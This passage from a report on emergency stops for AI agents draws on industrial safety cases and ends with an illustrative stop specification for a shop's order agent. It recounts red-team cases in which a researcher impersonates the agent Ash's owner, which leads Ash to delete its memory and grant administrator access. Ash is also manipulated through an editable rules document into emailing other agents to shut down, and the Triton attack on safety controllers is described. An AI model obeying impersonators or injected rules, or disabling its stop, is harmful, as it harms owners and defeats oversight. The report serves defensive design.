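It is harder to let anyone nearby stop an agent than an escalator, where the danger is obvious and a needless stop usually does little harm. Perez breaks the problem into what can be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. The system must first verify that the command came from the person it names.

*Agents of Chaos* (Natalie Shapira and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Ash that had to work out for itself whether orders on the chat service Discord came from its owner, Chris. A researcher changed his display name to "Chris" and gave Ash orders. In their existing channel, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID number had not changed, and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation, and Ash accepted him as the owner.

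He had Ash delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of people, and give him administrator access. It is less clear how far the shutdown went. Ash complied, according to the case summary, but according to the screenshot caption it began preparing a shutdown.

In another case, a researcher persuaded Ash to follow rules in an online document that the researcher could edit. He later added a "security test day" on which Ash was to make other agents shut down, and Ash sent at least one of them a manipulative email. An agent that accepts stop commands as ordinary messages can therefore receive them from other agents.

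Refusing suspicious commands can also lock out the real owner. A researcher emailed two agents from his own address, claiming to be their owner and saying that someone had stolen the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly refused to believe him, but they checked his claim by messaging the supposedly stolen Discord account to ask whether it was genuine. If the theft had been real, the thief could have said yes, and the true owner would have had no way to stop the agents.

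These single demonstrations show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. The remedy is the same either way. The program that receives a stop command should check its digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the language model should have no part in that check. The command should also name the run to stop and carry a time and a serial number, so that the program can reject an old command that someone has recorded and sent again.

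Keys that block false commands can also block real ones. Suppose five employees hold keys, each employee can be reached nine times out of ten, and each key has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen in a given year.

| Who must approve | Chance that enough people are reachable | Yearly chance that thieves have enough keys |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 99.999% | 4.9% |
| Any two of the five | 99.95% | 0.1% |
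| Two named people | 81% | 0.01% |

Requiring any two of the five employees gives most of the protection and loses very little availability, which is the same reason plants use two-out-of-three voting. These figures, like the plants', assume that failures are independent. If all five employees log in through the same service, one outage could lock them all out. Finding a second person also takes time. A shop could let any one employee block new orders, which is easy to reverse, and require two for a stop that affects every customer.

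### An attack on the safety system itself

A stop needs protection from people who want to disable it as well as from people who want to misuse it. In 2017, attackers installed malware called Triton on the Schneider Electric safety controllers of a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia. According to the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the attackers wanted the plant to run unsafely while appearing normal. A grand jury has charged an employee of a Russian defence research institute, but the case has not been tried.

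The malware instead caused a fault that made the safety system shut the refinery down twice. Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022) explain in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* that the controllers detected a failed check on their own code and moved the plant to its safe state. If the controllers had kept running after the failed check, they would have left the attackers in control of the last automatic defence.

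The shutdowns looked like equipment faults, and the refinery's safety-system support did not at first suspect an attack. The refinery called in security specialists only after repeated failures, and they found the malware. This is a strong practical reason to investigate every false trip, because staff who had grown used to false trips might just have restarted the plant each time.

The attackers could reach the controllers because the refinery had not properly separated the safety network from its other networks. Each controller has a physical key that must be in the "program" position before anyone can change the controller's code. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that the key was in that position during the attack. Schneider Electric advises customers to turn the key back after each change and lock it away. Jeffries and colleagues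 also recommend an alarm that sounds whenever a controller enters programming mode.

The equivalent for an agent is the permission to edit the stop's code, its limits or its list of authorised people. The agent should never have this permission, and staff's everyday credentials should not include it either. Changing the stop calls for stricter checks than using it, because people usually notice a false stop within minutes but may not notice that the stop has been disabled until they need it.

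### Who decides on a restart

After a trip puts a plant into its safe state, IEC 61511 requires the plant to stay there until someone resets the system, unless the specification states otherwise. The guidance adds that a restart should normally require manual action by the operator.

An automatic reset would often respond to an effect of the stop itself. If high pressure closes an inlet valve, the pressure falls because the valve is closed. A system that reopened the valve as soon as the pressure looked normal would repeat the same fault. Similarly, a monitor detects no wrongful charges from a stopped agent, even if nobody has repaired it.

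The Boeing 737 MAX's return to service is a well-documented example of a restart that depended on evidence. Two crashes killed 346 people after a flight-control system called MCAS, acting on faulty sensor data, pushed the aircraft's nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft in March 2019 and lifted the order on 18 November 2020.

The FAA had first identified six design issues and one maintenance issue that needed fixing, according to *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, which the US Senate's commerce committee published. According to AviationPros' *FAA Finalizes its Plan for the Return of Boeing's 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing had to limit what MCAS could do, add an alert for a faulty sensor and reroute some wiring.

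The regulator also had the solution checked by an advisory board whose members had not worked on the first certification. They came from NASA, the US Air Force, a government transport research centre and the FAA itself, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022). The FAA dealt with all of the board's return-to-service recommendations before it lifted the order. It also considered a joint evaluation and public comments when it settled the new crew procedures, according to its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020).

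Lifting the Boeing 737 Max grounding order gave general permission to fly, but each airline, aircraft and crew still had to pass separate checks, so no aircraft returned to the air that day. According to AIN's *FAA Lifts Grounding Order for Boeing 737 Max* (2020), the FAA had to approve each American airline's revised training programme, each aircraft needed the new software, and pilots had to train in simulators.

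Victims' families and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader objected to the FAA's review and to what they saw as the agency's close ties with Boeing, FLYING reported. The board was not fully independent, since some members worked for the FAA. The evidence concerned only the faults behind the grounding, so it could not show that the rest of the aircraft was safe. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the FAA grounded that model for 20 days.

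Few companies could keep an agent switched off for 20 months, but they can follow the same steps on a smaller scale. Someone finds the cause, people who did not build the agent check the repair, and the agent returns to a small share of the work before it takes on the rest. The rarer the fault, the more testing the repair needs. If an agent made a wrongful charge once in 1,000 orders, a test on 100 orders would miss the fault about 90 per cent of the time. It takes about 3,000 orders without a wrongful charge to be 95 per cent sure that the rate has fallen. The company can gather most of that evidence before any customer is at risk by replaying recorded orders on a copy of the agent with a simulated bank.

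### A specification for the order-handling agent

The specification below is original to this report, and its figures are illustrative. It assumes that the shop takes an order every 10 seconds, authorises each payment immediately and collects the money only when the courier picks up the parcel, at least two hours later. All the agent's outside actions pass through a gate like Khan's.

| Item | Specification |
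|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent takes money that a customer does not owe, for example by charging twice or charging the wrong amount. |
| Trigger | The monitor finds a payment authorisation that does not match the customer's order, or misses two of its one-minute checks in a row. Any one of five authorised employees can also send a signed stop command. |
| Safe state | The gate refuses all new actions by the agent. The website still accepts orders and tells customers that confirmation will follow. Staff can hold this state for four hours, after which the website stops taking orders. |
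| Time limit | The last wrongful authorisation comes no more than 3 minutes after the first. Clean-up finishes within an hour, before any courier collects a parcel. |
| Stop type | Controlled stop: the gate closes first, the harness has 30 seconds to save its records, and then the server ends the process and revokes the agent's credentials. |
| Clean-up | Ordinary code with its own credential asks the bank about every unfinished payment, cancels wrongful authorisations and releases the stock. A clerk gets a list of anything that fails. |
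| False-stop budget | No more than four a year. After a fifth, engineers must improve the monitor before anyone may relax its limits. |
| Bypass rule | A manager who did not request the bypass may suspend the monitor's trigger for up to four hours. A clerk then approves every payment, and the gate allows one a minute. The bypass ends automatically, and nobody may bypass the manual stop. |
| Test interval | A live drill every five weeks, and a full automatic test on a copy after any change to the model, harness, tools or gate. |
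| Restart condition | Staff know the cause, the clerk's list is empty, and the repaired agent has handled 3,000 recorded orders without a mistake. Two people approve the restart, one of whom did not build the agent. It handles a tenth of orders for a day before it takes the rest. |

The 3-minute limit allows for the slowest case, in which a fault begins just after a successful check and the monitor then fails. Two missed checks take 120 seconds, the gate needs 2 seconds to close, and a payment request already on its way may take another 10, making 132 seconds in total. At the normal rate, up to 18 customers could receive a wrongful authorisation in 3 minutes. A malfunctioning agent might work faster, so the gate should also limit it to 12 authorisations a minute, which caps the number at 36.

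The monitor has to read the orders from the website's own records, which the agent must not be able to edit. Otherwise, an agent that misread an order could write the same mistake into the record, and the charge would appear to match.

The table covers only one hazard. If the agent might also leak customers' addresses by email, the shop needs a second specification, whose safe state would probably block all outgoing mail. Each stop is reasonable by itself, but if both act together, the shop can't email customers during the first clean-up to say that it has cancelled their payments. Customers will find their orders cancelled without explanation, and many will order again. The shop could avoid this by sending the notices through a separate mail service that accepts only a fixed text and an order number.
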